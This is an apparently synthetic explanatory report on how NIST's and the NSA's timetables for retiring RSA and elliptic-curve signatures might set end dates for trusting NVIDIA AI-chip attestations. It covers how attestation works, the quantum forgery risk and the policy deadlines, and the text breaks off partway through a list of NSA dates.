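# Deadlines for retiring RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography as models for ending trust in AI chip attestations

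## What is an AI chip attestation, and why might it need an end date?

An attestation is a chip's signed statement about its identity, firmware and configuration, which someone can check remotely. Makers of AI chips, the processors that train and run large AI models, offer attestation because the chips are often in data centres that the user doesn't own. A hospital that rents a chip to process patient records cannot physically inspect the server, but it can request an attestation from the chip and send it to a verifier, the person or service that checks attestations and decides whether to accept them.

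NVIDIA, the leading maker of these chips, has documented elliptic-curve signatures for several of its products. A large enough quantum computer could forge these signatures. Nobody has publicly shown such a machine, but whoever builds the first one could write attestations for chips they do not control, and verifiers would accept them.

The US standards agency NIST and the US National Security Agency have both published schedules for retiring RSA and elliptic-curve signatures. In the 2010s, browser makers stopped trusting website certificates that relied on SHA-1, an ageing algorithm. These deadlines might serve as models for AI chips. No law or published proposal found by December 2026 sets a date after which an AI chip's attestation is no longer accepted.

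### Signatures, hashes and certificate chains

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The owner signs with a private key, which stays secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. In ECDSA, the elliptic-curve signature scheme that NVIDIA uses, the private key is a random whole number d. The public key is a point Q = dG on a curve, which the owner calculates by adding a fixed starting point G to itself d times, under a special rule for adding points. On the standard curve P-384, d is 384 bits long. A computer can calculate Q from d in several hundred steps, but the best known method for recovering d from Q on an ordinary computer takes about 2^192 steps, which is too many to be feasible.

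To sign a message, the owner first runs it through a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint, h. Changing one letter changes the whole fingerprint, and with a sound hash function nobody can find a second message that shares it. The owner then picks a fresh secret number k, takes r as the horizontal coordinate of the point kG, and computes s = (h + rd)/k, doing the arithmetic modulo n, the number of distinct points that G generates. The signature is the pair (r, s). The verifier computes (h/s)G + (r/s)Q and accepts the signature if the horizontal coordinate of the result is r. The sum equals kG if the signer used the right d. The check doesn't depend on where d was stored or which machine computed the signature.

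A verifier cannot tell from a public key alone whose it is, so it relies on a certificate, a signed file stating that the key belongs to a particular holder. The key that signed the certificate may need its own certificate, and so on up to a root key that verifiers trust from the start. This series is called a certificate chain. For example, NVIDIA's *TPM Certificates* describes a chain for the company's switch trays in which a root key certifies an intermediate key, the intermediate key certifies a separate key for each manufacturing facility, and the facility's key certifies the individual device.

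### One attestation, step by step

Suppose a company wants to run a private model on a rented H100, a GPU from NVIDIA's Hopper generation. The company's software runs in a confidential virtual machine, an isolated part of the server whose memory the main processor encrypts so that the server's owner can't read it. The verifier has to check the GPU before the GPU may handle any of the company's data. NVIDIA has not published a full specification of how this works. Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, reconstructed the process from patents, talks, driver source code and their own experiments, and they mark some of it as speculation. Nertney (2023), in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, gives NVIDIA's own outline. The two accounts agree on the substance but differ slightly in the order of the steps.

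The exchange starts with a nonce, a random number used only once, which has at least 128 bits on NVIDIA's system. The chip must include this number in the statement it signs. Otherwise, a dishonest server owner could record an attestation from a healthy chip and replay it later for a tampered one. NVIDIA's remote verification service also stores each nonce for 24 hours with a hash of the device's public key, so that it can reject a second request with the same pair.

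The chip then collects its measurements, which are mostly hashes of its firmware and settings. Gu and colleagues found that an H100 report holds 64 such records, along with a block of data that identifies the driver and firmware versions. For example, NVIDIA's *ConnectX-8 Measurements* lists a network card's measurements, which include hashes of its firmware, firmware settings and hardware configuration, as well as version numbers and a record of whether anyone has enabled debugging.

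The chip uses an attestation key to sign the nonce and the measurements together. It regenerates this key at every full reset. A more permanent key, the device identity key, signs a certificate for the attestation key. The device identity key is a private signing key bound to one chip, and trust in that chip's attestations depends on it.

Next, the verifier checks the certificate chain, which has five certificates on the H100. Two come from the GPU (one for the attestation key, one for the device identity key) and three from NVIDIA's driver software. Because an attacker might have altered the driver, the verifier replaces the root certificate it received with its own stored copy. It then checks each signature up to that root and queries an NVIDIA online service to see whether the company has revoked any of the certificates, meaning withdrawn them early. If the chain passes, the verifier checks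 the signature on the report itself.

A valid signature shows that the report came from a genuine chip, but the chip might be running outdated or vulnerable firmware. So the verifier fetches files of reference values, which are the hashes NVIDIA publishes for approved firmware and drivers. It checks the files' own signatures and certificate chain, then compares every measurement in the report with the reference values. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the results that the company's verifier reports, including the nonce, the GPU model, whether secure boot was on and whether the reference files matched the firmware version. If every check passes, the user can start using the GPU.

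If a check fails, the user is told. Nertney describes one error message for a revoked certificate and another for an invalid signature. A measurement that differs from its reference value also stops the process.

### Which signatures current hardware uses

Nertney describes the H100's device identity key as an ECC-384 key unique to each device, which almost certainly means it uses the P-384 curve. The most explicit statement is about a later product, the GB200, a rack-sized system from NVIDIA's Blackwell generation. NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* lists the five attesting parts of the tray that holds the rack's switches: the management controller, a programmable logic chip, the processor's boot firmware, the switch chip and a security module that covers the start of the operating system. All five sign with ECDSA P-384 and hash with SHA-384.

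That list does not include the Blackwell GPUs themselves. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) excludes details of the algorithms from its scope. But according to NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example*, the process for a single Blackwell GPU is identical to that for Hopper, including the software, and customers need no code changes. This suggests that Blackwell GPUs also sign with P-384, though NVIDIA does not say so in that example.

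The obvious improvement for Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, would be to sign attestations with a post-quantum algorithm, one designed to resist quantum computers. NIST standardised one such algorithm, ML-DSA, in 2024. Searches in December 2026 found no NVIDIA statement on whether Vera Rubin does this. NVIDIA advertises confidential computing in its technical description of the Rubin GPU but does not name a signature algorithm there. It has also published certificates for "VR NVL" switch trays. NVIDIA's *NDIS Platform Root Certificate* lists their names and fingerprints but not their key types, which anyone could read from the certificate files.

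The networking parts of NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 rack provide one indirect clue. Every rack ships with ConnectX-9 network cards, and NVIDIA lists version 1.1 of SPDM, an industry protocol for querying devices, as the basis for attestation on ConnectX-9 and on the NVLink 6 switch chip. That version dates from 2020, and its only standard signature algorithms are RSA and ECDSA. The networking parts therefore probably still use signatures that a large quantum computer could forge. This is weak evidence about the GPU, and it isn't conclusive about the network cards either, since NVIDIA may support newer versions of the protocol than the one it lists.

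### What manufacture fixes and what firmware can change

The date matters more because part of the signing method is built into the chip, so NVIDIA can't replace it with a software update. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns the device identity key into each H100's fuses, tiny one-way switches in the silicon, and then destroys every other copy of the private key. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes the same process for Blackwell and adds that the key is never exposed to software, firmware or the host system. The table separates the permanent parts of the system from the rest.

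| Part of the attestation system | When it takes its form | Can anyone change it afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| Device identity key | At manufacture, in fuses | No |
| First boot code | At manufacture, in read-only memory | No |
| Attestation key | At each full reset, from measurements of the chip | The chip regenerates it, but the device identity key must certify it |
| Firmware | At each boot | Yes, if NVIDIA has signed the new version |
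| Reference values and the verifier's copy of the root certificate | Outside the chip, at any time | Yes |

Network cards follow a similar pattern. According to NVIDIA's *ConnectX-9 Certificates*, the card comes from the factory with a device certificate in write-protected memory, and its boot code generates the last two certificates in the chain each time the card starts.

Some fuses can still be programmed after the chip leaves the factory. On Hopper GPUs, for example, a diagnostic routine can disable a faulty memory channel by programming fuses. NVIDIA had to warn customers that this repair changes the chip's measurements, which causes drivers older than r550.127.05 to reject a working GPU. But programming a fuse is irreversible, so a private key already set in fuses cannot be replaced.

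NVIDIA could in principle write firmware that signs with a post-quantum algorithm, if the chip has enough memory and speed. The new key would still need a certificate, and the only secret NVIDIA has documented for proving which chip is requesting it is the elliptic-curve key in the chip's fuses. Any way around this would depend on the chip.

### How a quantum computer would forge an attestation

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a method by which a quantum computer could recover d from Q. It uses the function f(a, b) = aG + bQ. Because Q = dG, this equals (a + bd)G, so the value stays the same whenever a rises by d and b falls by 1. The private key d is therefore the spacing of a repeating pattern, which an ordinary computer has no quick way to find. A quantum computer can hold a combination of all pairs (a, b) and evaluate f on the whole combination. Shor's algorithm then applies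 a quantum Fourier transform, which makes the outcomes that do not fit the pattern cancel out. Without this step, reading the result would give one random pair and no useful information. With it, reading the result gives two numbers u and v such that v = du modulo n, and dividing v by u modulo n gives d. The work grows roughly with the cube of the key's length, so a somewhat longer key is no defence. A closely related method breaks RSA by factoring a large number.

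Calculating d requires only Q, which is public by design and sits in the chip's certificate, so an attacker needs no access to the chip. NVIDIA's protections around the fuses stop people from reading d out of the hardware, but not from calculating it. An attacker who has d can create an attestation key, certify it with the stolen identity key, and use it to sign the verifier's nonce along with approved firmware measurements copied from NVIDIA's reference values. The verifier's equation balances because the attacker used the same d that the chip would have used. Known quantum attacks leave SHA-384 with ample strength, so the hashes are not the weak point. Examining the signature more closely would not reveal the forgery, because ECDSA signatures depend on a random value, k, and a forger who picks k at random produces the same spread of values as the chip.

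The damage depends on which key the attacker recovers. A device identity key would let them impersonate one chip. If the keys further up the certificate chain are also elliptic-curve keys, recovering one would let the attacker issue certificates for any number of nonexistent chips. NVIDIA could revoke a certificate once it learned of the problem, but calculating a key from public data leaves no trace at NVIDIA or on the chip.

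Archived attestations would lose value too. Suppose someone keeps an old report as proof of what a chip was running in, say, 2027. A forger could later produce a fake report with a nonce and firmware versions from that year, and people would need independent evidence of when the real report was filed to distinguish the two.

### What relies on the signature

AI chip attestation is used today mainly for confidential computing. A customer releases secrets, such as the key that decrypts a proprietary model, only after the chip has passed attestation, which NVIDIA says typically happens once, at startup. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how the GPU also withholds the keys for its encrypted session until the chain validates. A forged attestation would lead the customer to send the decryption key to a machine without these protections,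 whose owner could then copy the model. The number of exposed systems is growing. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* offers attestation on Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin GPUs, and Intel (2026) runs a separate service that verifies Hopper and Blackwell.

NVIDIA is also extending attestation beyond confidential computing. In a June 2026 conference talk, NVIDIA engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) presented plans to attest the dozens of GPUs, processors and switches in a Vera Rubin rack as one system, and to use attestation for what they call fleet intelligence.

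Some policymakers want to go further and check where exported chips are. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025, would require this. In one design, a server at a known location sends the chip a nonce and times the signed reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within a millisecond is at most 150 kilometres away. The signature ties the answer to a particular chip. A smuggler with a forged key could leave a small computer near the server to answer for a chip on another continent. Proposals to check what chips run, for example whether a data centre is training a model above an agreed size, have the same weakness if they rely on records signed by the chip itself.

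These governance checks are arguably more exposed than commercial uses of attestation. A cloud company that rents out confidential GPUs has little to gain from deceiving its customers and would need a quantum computer to do it this way. The parties to an export control regime or an arms-control-style agreement on AI are governments, which are among the most likely to have such a computer early and may have strong reasons to cheat.

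In all these cases the verifier's software would report success, because it can detect a revoked certificate or an invalid signature but not a valid signature made by the wrong party. The first organisation able to forge P-384 signatures may keep quiet about it, so waiting for a public demonstration could mean accepting forgeries for years. Someone therefore has to choose a date in advance after which verifiers reject the old signatures, no matter when the chip was made. They would have to do so without knowing when forgery will become possible, and a date that is too early would leave working chips unable to prove what they are.

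## What do NIST's 2030 and 2035 dates require?

NIST writes the cryptography standards for the US government's civilian systems, and many companies follow them by choice. On 27 October 2026 it published its final timetable for retiring the algorithms that a quantum computer could break. RSA and elliptic curves become deprecated after 2030 and disallowed after 2035. A federal agency could rely on an AI chip's P-384 attestations as before until the end of 2030 and at its own risk until the end of 2035, when it would have to stop.

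The timetable is guidance and does not have the force of law. A presidential order of June 2026 sets earlier, binding dates for the most sensitive federal systems, but neither document generally requires private companies to reject old signatures. The dates may also be replaced before long, since NIST said in December 2026 that a faster timetable would follow soon.

### What "deprecated" and "disallowed" mean

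*Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths* (Barker and Roginsky, 2024), a draft revision of NIST's guide SP 800-131A, defines four terms for an algorithm's status. Agencies may use an acceptable algorithm as long as they follow the relevant guidance. They may still use a deprecated algorithm, but it carries some security risk, and the data's owner must examine that risk and decide whether to use it. A disallowed algorithm is "no longer allowed for the stated purpose". Legacy use means that agencies may apply the algorithm only to information already protected with it, for example to decrypt an old file or verify an old signature.

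Signing and verifying each count as a separate "stated purpose," so an algorithm can have one status for signing and another for verifying. For example, NIST has for years barred agencies from signing with 1024-bit RSA keys but let them verify old signatures made with those keys.

Deprecation leaves the data owner to decide whether to accept the risk. With a rented GPU, the data owner is the customer who is about to send secrets to the chip, not NVIDIA or the cloud company. An agency that received a P-384 attestation in 2033 would have to consider whether somebody might already be able to forge one, but could still accept the attestation if it judged the risk to be small.

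### What changed between the draft and the final

NIST measures an algorithm's strength against ordinary computers in bits, where 112 bits means that breaking it takes about 2^112 operations. RSA with 2048-bit keys and the small elliptic curve P-224 both have 112 bits of strength. The widely used curve P-256 has 128, and P-384 has 192. These differences offer little protection against Shor's algorithm, but they determined what each key's owner had to do under the first version of the timetable.

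*Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2024), the draft NIST published in November 2024, proposed to deprecate RSA and ECDSA signatures after 2030 only at the 112-bit level. This relaxed NIST's earlier plan to disallow that level outright on 1 January 2031. Organisations could keep their 112-bit keys while they moved to post-quantum signatures, instead of moving to larger RSA keys first. Keys at 128 bits or above, such as P-384, would stay acceptable through 31 December 2035 and be disallowed from the next day.

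The final version, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), has the same title and authors. The main change for AI chips, according to Ivezic's *NIST IR 8547 Final* (2026), is that NIST now deprecates RSA and elliptic curves after 2030 at all approved key sizes, including the strongest. EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026) and Observatorio Blockchain's *NIST fija el calendario para jubilar la criptografía clásica* (2026) are consistent with this. Both news reports give deprecation after 2030 and disallowance after 2035, with no exception for longer keys. The table shows the effect on a chip that signs its attestations with P-384.

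| Period | New P-384 signatures under the 2024 draft | New P-384 signatures under the 2026 final, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Until 31 December 2030 | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| 1 January 2031 to 31 December 2035 | Acceptable | Deprecated |
| From 1 January 2036 | Disallowed | Disallowed |

Only the middle row changes, but it covers much of the working life of chips on sale today. If an agency installs P-384 GPUs at the start of 2028 and keeps them for six years, their signatures would have been acceptable throughout under the draft. Under the final version, they are acceptable for the first three years and deprecated for the last three.

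EconoTimes reports that NIST left five years between the two dates to give lower-risk systems and older technology more time to migrate.

### Two objections to the draft

The change for strong keys matches a request that NIST received within an hour of releasing the draft, though the request may not have been the reason for it. Dustin Moody, the mathematician who leads NIST's post-quantum project, announced the draft on a public mailing list in *NISTIR 8647, Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, 2024), whose title misprints the report's number. Mike Gardiner replied that it seemed odd to use an algorithm as if it were acceptable a few months before it became disallowed. He asked why NIST did not mark all the key sizes deprecated in 2030 or 2033.

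The second objection concerned hybrids, which combine an old algorithm with a post-quantum one. A hybrid signature usually consists of two signatures on the same message, and the verifier accepts the message only if both are valid. An AI chip could sign each attestation with both ECDSA and ML-DSA. A forger would then have to break both, so the attestation would remain secure if either a quantum computer broke ECDSA or someone found a flaw in ML-DSA, which is much newer. If the verifier accepted either signature alone, a forger would need to break only the weaker algorithm.

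The cryptographer D. J. Bernstein asked whether NIST's dates for elliptic curves also applied to hybrids, which combine elliptic curves with a post-quantum algorithm. He wanted NIST to retire elliptic curves used alone much faster, but to state clearly that hybrids remained allowed. He expected readers to interpret the draft's wording differently, and they did. One commenter took it to forbid elliptic curves in any form after 2035. John Mattsson of Ericsson thought a hybrid would remain usable but would count as no stronger than its post-quantum component.

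Commenters also disagreed about whether hybrids were worthwhile. Gardiner argued that the extra complexity would produce exploitable bugs for the sake of a few years' use. Mattsson had argued earlier that day that many early post-quantum implementations had severe bugs, and that a 2035 deadline would force companies to deploy them anyway, so most industries would very likely choose hybrids. He replied to Gardiner that a hybrid remains secure if an attack breaks only one of its two algorithms. Both concerns matter for chips, because a manufacturer cannot patch a bug or replace a flawed algorithm in first boot code once the chip has left the factory.

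The next day, Andrew Regenscheid, who co-wrote the report, wrote that NIST had not meant the disallowance after 2035 to cover hybrids that include an approved post-quantum algorithm. A hybrid has to remain secure even if only the approved half is secure, and NIST will treat the other half as it treats any unapproved algorithm. The final version keeps a section on hybrid signatures, and Ivezic reports that this version confirms a route to official validation for hybrid key exchange. A chip that signs with both ECDSA and ML-DSA should therefore remain usable after 2035 if ML-DSA is still approved.

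### New signatures and old ones

NIST distinguishes between creating new signatures and verifying old ones. A contract signed in 2029 could qualify for legacy use when someone checks it in 2036. A live attestation always needs a new signature, because the verifier sends a fresh nonce that the chip has to sign on the spot. In 2036, signing it with RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography would be disallowed, even for a chip made in 2026. For live attestations, a ban on new signatures therefore works like a stop-accepting date, after which verifiers reject the old algorithm.

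This is an inference from NIST's definitions. Both versions of the report discuss the same four uses (code signing, authentication of users and machines, network protocols, and email and documents). Chip attestation is not one of them, and the closest is machine authentication.

The certificate chain is more complicated because its signatures have different ages. On an H100, the device identity key signs a new certificate for the attestation key after every full reset, so that signature would be new in 2036. NVIDIA signed the device's own certificate years earlier, so a verifier might claim legacy use for it. But Barker and Roginsky say that applications processing data under legacy use should, by default, treat it as having no more assurance of integrity than unprotected data. Under that rule, a certificate is no better evidence of which key belongs to which chip than an unsigned note. If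 an agency followed the rule strictly, even a chip that signed its reports with ML-DSA would fail when its certificates depended on ECDSA alone.

An archived attestation fits legacy use better. An agency could still verify a 2027 report in 2036. But Regenscheid told the mailing list that people must assume a disallowed signature scheme is open to forgery, so the agency would also need independent evidence of the report's date. Barker and Roginsky also want software to show users clearly which results come from legacy algorithms, so a verifier that showed the same green tick for legacy and current algorithms would fall short of their draft.

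### Who has to comply

The timetable comes from IR 8547, a NIST internal report that does not bind anyone by itself. SP 800-131A has more weight, because NIST issues it under a 2014 law that makes NIST responsible for federal information security standards. Under that law, NIST's standards apply to national security systems only if the officials in charge of those systems approve, and the NSA runs a separate schedule for them. Organisations outside government may follow SP 800-131A voluntarily.

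The 2035 date comes from National Security Memorandum 10, which President Biden signed in 2022. It called on the country to remove as much of the danger from quantum computers "as is feasible" by 2035, which leaves considerable leeway. In the draft, Moody and colleagues called 2035 the primary target for federal systems and expected some to move earlier and others more slowly.

Executive Order 14412, from June 2026, sets firmer deadlines. EconoTimes reports that specified high-value assets and high-impact systems must use post-quantum key establishment by 31 December 2030 and post-quantum signatures by 31 December 2031. Key establishment is the step in which two computers agree on a secret key before exchanging encrypted data. A high-value asset is information or a system whose loss would seriously damage an agency's work, and a high-impact system is one whose breach could cause severe or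 catastrophic harm. Pogorelec (2026), in *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption*, adds that other sensitive systems can fall under the same deadlines if the government prioritises them.

A memorandum from the White House budget office, OMB M-26-15, covers the rest of the civilian government. According to PostQuantum.com's *NIST IR 8547* (2024, updated June 2026), the memorandum tells agencies to align their migration plans with NIST's report and to finish the remaining systems by 2035. This gives NIST's guidance some indirect force, because an agency that ignores the report departs from an instruction by the office that oversees its budget, even though it breaks no NIST rule.

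Suppose a health agency runs a high-impact system on rented GPUs that sign with P-384. It could rely on the attestations as normal through 2030. In 2031 the algorithm would be deprecated, and the agency would have to weigh the risk of using it. From 1 January 2032 the order would require post-quantum signatures, four years before NIST's general cut-off. This assumes that the order's signature deadline covers attestations from chips inside the system, which officials would have to decide. A private hospital renting identical GPUs would face none of these deadlines unless a contract or another regulator imposed them.

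### Why signatures have a later date than encryption

An attacker can record encrypted data today and decrypt it once a quantum computer can break the encryption. Security specialists call this "harvest now, decrypt later". Replacing the algorithm in 2032 does not protect a message recorded in 2027, so agencies need to replace key establishment early.

A live signature is different. If a verifier sent a chip a nonce in 2027, checked the attestation it returned and released a decryption key, an attacker who learns to forge signatures in 2034 can't take part in that exchange because it is already over. Moody and colleagues write in the draft that an authentication system stays secure as long as its algorithms and keys are secure at the moment of authentication.

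The draft includes a formula, Mosca's theorem, that clarifies the difference. Let X be the years that data must stay secret, Y the years that migration will take, and Z the years until someone builds a quantum computer that can break the old algorithm. An organisation is too late if X + Y is greater than Z. Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for 20 years and it needs 5 years to migrate. Records that it encrypts just before it finishes must stay secret until 25 years from now, so a quantum computer built before then would expose some of them. For a live attestation, X is close to zero, so with the same 5-year migration the hospital is exposed only if the quantum computer arrives within 5 years.

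The argument weakens in three situations that matter for AI chips. The first is when attestations are kept as records. If an inspector keeps attestations from 2027 as evidence of what a data centre was running and may need them in 2040, X is 13 years, not zero. Mike Ounsworth raised the general point in his comments on the draft. He objected that NIST had made encryption look like the only urgent case and wanted it to mention the "eventual forgery of long-lived signed data" as well.

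Long migrations are another difficulty. A device identity key in a GPU's fuses lasts as long as the GPU, whereas a website can replace its signing key in minutes. The migration time Y therefore includes designing a new chip, selling it and waiting for customers to retire the old ones. NIST estimates that a new algorithm takes 10 to 20 years to go from standard to full use. It published its main post-quantum standards in August 2024, so full use would come between 2034 and 2044, and most of that range is after the 2035 deadline.

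The third problem is that operators may not find out in time that they must disable the old algorithms. The draft lets authentication systems keep using them until a capable quantum computer becomes available, and whoever first uses one for forgery may keep it secret.

### How the dates reach chip makers

NIST influences what federal agencies can buy, although it does not regulate NVIDIA. It exerts this influence mainly through FIPS 140, a standard for cryptographic modules, which are the hardware or software that performs encryption and signing. An accredited laboratory tests a vendor's module against the standard, and NIST and its Canadian partner agency then validate the module by issuing a certificate. Federal agencies must use validated modules when they protect sensitive information with cryptography, and cloud companies that host federal data generally must too.

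Once NIST disallows an algorithm for signing, a module can no longer offer it as an approved way to sign. The vendor has to add an approved algorithm and go through validation again, or give up sales that depend on the certificate. In the draft, NIST also committed to accommodating hybrid (double) signatures in FIPS 140 validation when at least one of the algorithms is approved.

NIST's existing rules for hybrid key exchange let a designer join two secrets if the first comes from an approved method. Commenters on the draft pointed out that protocol designers had ordered the secrets to satisfy this rule, sometimes putting the elliptic-curve secret first. Darren Johnson of Thales asked what would happen in 2035, when elliptic-curve methods would lose approval. Russ Housley warned that changing the order would force every implementer to alter products that already worked together. Moody and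 colleagues had said in the draft that NIST would widen the rule to include post-quantum methods. A chip maker that fixes such a format in hardware would find it harder to change than a software company would.

The draft also contains advice that chip makers could act on now. Some devices check signatures with code that nobody can update after manufacture. If such a device might still be in use when quantum computers can forge signatures, Moody and colleagues advise designing it to require post-quantum signatures on its software from the start. This applies to a GPU whose first boot code sits in read-only memory. Without that protection, a forger could sign malicious firmware that the chip would accept, and the chip might then attest to it with a genuine key. The advice covers only the signatures a chip checks, but a new design could also have the chip sign its attestations with a post-quantum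 algorithm.

Procurement may also lead vendors to disclose more. According to EconoTimes, Executive Order 14412 calls for guidance within 270 days on the minimum contents of a cryptographic bill of materials, an inventory of the algorithms in a product. That deadline falls in early 2027. If agencies then demanded such inventories for GPUs, NVIDIA would have to state which algorithm Vera Rubin uses to sign attestations, which it had not done publicly by December 2026.

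It is unclear how far this pressure extends. An agency might verify attestations with validated software and treat the chip's own signing key as outside the validated module. NVIDIA might also decide that federal sales do not justify changing its hardware. But it sells the same GPU designs to many kinds of customer, and a separate federal version would be expensive, so if federal buyers insisted on post-quantum attestation, private customers would probably get it too.

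### A faster timetable

These dates had stood for five weeks when NIST reopened them. On 2 December 2026, three US government bodies, including the NSA, announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in current use. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the agencies also said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The next day, NIST (2026) told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their planned move to post-quantum cryptography, starting with high-risk systems. It remained confident in its post-quantum standards. Soghoian (2026) adds in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that NIST is reassessing its quantum-vulnerable standards and will soon release a more aggressive timetable for deprecating them. NIST did not name any algorithms or give new dates.

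Two years earlier, Ounsworth had pointed out that the draft gave NIST no way to bring its dates forward if quantum computing advanced faster than expected. In the end, the pressure came from AI research, and NIST is having to revise a timetable that companies had only just begun to plan around.

In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026), who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography library, analyzes the guidance that the NSA issued alongside the announcement. He infers from the NSA's wording that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, but that P-384 might be fine as a stopgap. The government has not confirmed this. If he is right, it is fairly good news for NVIDIA's documented attestation keys, which use P-384. However, P-384 belongs to the same family of curves, and Valsorda warns that attacks only get better.

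The case for giving signatures a later date assumes that nobody can forge one yet, so it is much weaker if he is right that an ordinary computer can break some of these curves. Valsorda therefore now treats post-quantum authentication as an immediate task, although he would still start with encryption. A company buying GPUs that sign with P-384 in December 2026 cannot know how long NIST will consider their signatures acceptable, but it would be unwise to assume they will remain so until the end of 2030.

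## How does the NSA phase out the same algorithms?

The NSA sets the cryptographic rules for US national security systems, and it is retiring RSA and elliptic curves faster than NIST is. From 1 January 2027, new equipment for these systems must comply with the NSA's list of post-quantum algorithms. By the end of 2030, agencies must phase out equipment that cannot support those algorithms, and by the end of 2031 they must use the new algorithms, though each of the three dates allows exceptions.

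The NSA enforces this schedule mainly through purchasing. Commercial products that protect the government's sensitive systems must pass an official evaluation, and from 2028 the evaluators will reject new products without post-quantum algorithms. The rules cover only those systems, so private companies and foreign governments can keep trusting the same chips indefinitely.

### Which systems the rules cover

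A national security system is a government computer system used for military, intelligence or classified work. *CNSA 2.0 and New Security Requirements* (Stern, 2026) gives classified networks, GPS and weapon systems as examples. Stern, a post-quantum specialist at the NSA, says most systems of the Department of War (formerly Defense) and the intelligence agencies qualify. Some civilian agencies also run such systems.

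The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) gives the rules their current authority by requiring every agency with a national security system to obey the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body. The committee's Policy 15 is the standard for commercial cryptography in these systems and requires them to use the NSA's algorithm list. Executive Order 14412, the White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), exempts national security systems from its deadlines but requires the NSA to report on their migration every year.

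The memorandum also lets interim guidance from the NSA's director serve as the standard, so the NSA could tighten the rules without waiting for the committee to rewrite its policy. That may matter now, because US agencies announced on 2 December 2026 that AI companies had found weaknesses in some current cryptography.

### Which signatures the NSA permits

The list is called the Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0, or CNSA 2.0. Its predecessor, CNSA 1.0, allowed ECDSA on the P-384 curve with SHA-384, the same combination NVIDIA documents for its GB200 switch trays. NSA's *The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 and Quantum Computing FAQ* (2024) rules out larger RSA or elliptic-curve keys as a substitute for moving to the new list.

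For general signatures, CNSA 2.0 permits only ML-DSA-87, the largest of ML-DSA's three versions. Manufacturers may also sign software and firmware with LMS or XMSS, two older schemes that rely entirely on hash functions.

LMS signs messages using chains of hashes. The signer splits the hash of the message into digits, say from 0 to 255, and picks a secret random number for each digit. Hashing a secret 255 times gives the end of its chain, which goes into the public key. To sign the digit 7, the signer reveals the result of hashing that digit's secret 7 times. The verifier hashes this another 248 times and checks that the result matches the end of the chain. A forger could raise a digit by hashing further, but LMS also signs a checksum that falls when the message digits rise. Changing the message therefore always requires reversing a hash, which Shor's algorithm doesn't help with.

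Each set of secrets can safely sign only one message, because a second signature would reveal more values that a forger could use. LMS prepares many sets in advance and links them to one public key through a tree of hashes. A tree with ten levels allows 1,024 signatures, enough for a manufacturer that releases a few firmware versions a year. LMS would be awkward for a chip that signs attestations, because the chip would have to keep a record of which sets it had used, even after losing power. The NSA also doesn't approve LMS for signing attestations, so an AI chip in a national security system would have to use ML-DSA-87.

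NIST allows a wider choice, including SLH-DSA, which the NSA does not approve for any use in these systems. The NSA reasons that every extra algorithm makes it harder for products to work together. *NSA Updates CNSA 2.0 Guidance After NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Standards* (Ivezic, 2024) contrasts this with the position of Germany's security agency, which recommends SLH-DSA as a fallback because it doesn't depend on the same mathematical problems as ML-DSA. ML-DSA-87 would satisfy both NIST and the NSA, but a chip maker that fixed SLH-DSA or a smaller version of ML-DSA in hardware could satisfy NIST and still lose customers who must follow the NSA's rules.

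The NSA is also less enthusiastic about hybrids than NIST's commenters were. It argues that security products fail more often because of bugs and misconfiguration than because of broken algorithms, so extra complexity can reduce security. In *Transitioning National Security Systems to a Post Quantum Future*, Stern (2025) expects old and new certificates to coexist and accepts that some devices may need two identities. For a GPU, that would mean a P-384 identity for older verifiers and an ML-DSA-87 identity for newer ones, each with its own certificate chain.

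### Dates by product type

The NSA announced CNSA 2.0 in September 2022 with separate dates for different types of product. Entrust's *NSA announces new Post-Quantum resistant algorithm Suite 2.0 and Transition Timetable* (2022) described the dates, and the April 2024 edition of the NSA's FAQ lists them all.

| Product type | Support and prefer CNSA 2.0 by | Use only CNSA 2.0 by |
|---|---|---|
| Software and firmware signing | 2025, where available | 2030 |
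| Web browsers, web servers and cloud services | 2025 | 2033 |
| Traditional networking equipment, such as routers | 2026 | 2030 |
| Operating systems | 2027 | 2033 |
| Niche equipment, such as constrained devices and large certificate systems | 2030 | 2033 |
| Custom applications and legacy equipment | No date | Update or replace by 2033 |

A product that supports and prefers CNSA 2.0 uses the new algorithms when it can but may fall back on the old ones. After the later date, the old algorithms alone are no longer acceptable. The NSA may still allow a hybrid if a protocol or a shortage of products makes one necessary.

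The period between the two dates helps encryption much more than it helps signatures. Stern explains that if 99% of the devices on a network have moved to post-quantum encryption, about 98% of connections are safe, because both ends must have moved (0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.98). Protection against impersonation doesn't improve gradually like this, because as long as the network accepts some old signatures, a forger can impersonate a device that still uses them. Stern concludes that "little short of revoking/expiring quantum vulnerable credentials" will make a network quantum-resistant.

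The same would be true of AI chips. If a verifier accepted ML-DSA-87 from new GPUs and P-384 from old ones, a forger would claim to have an old GPU. Customers who accept only the new models would be safe, but everyone else would remain exposed until the verifier stopped accepting P-384.

### How the general dates fit in

The 2024 update to Policy 15 added dates that don't depend on the type of product. The December 2024 edition of the FAQ gives three:

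- By 1 January 2027, all new acquisitions must comply with CNSA 2.0.
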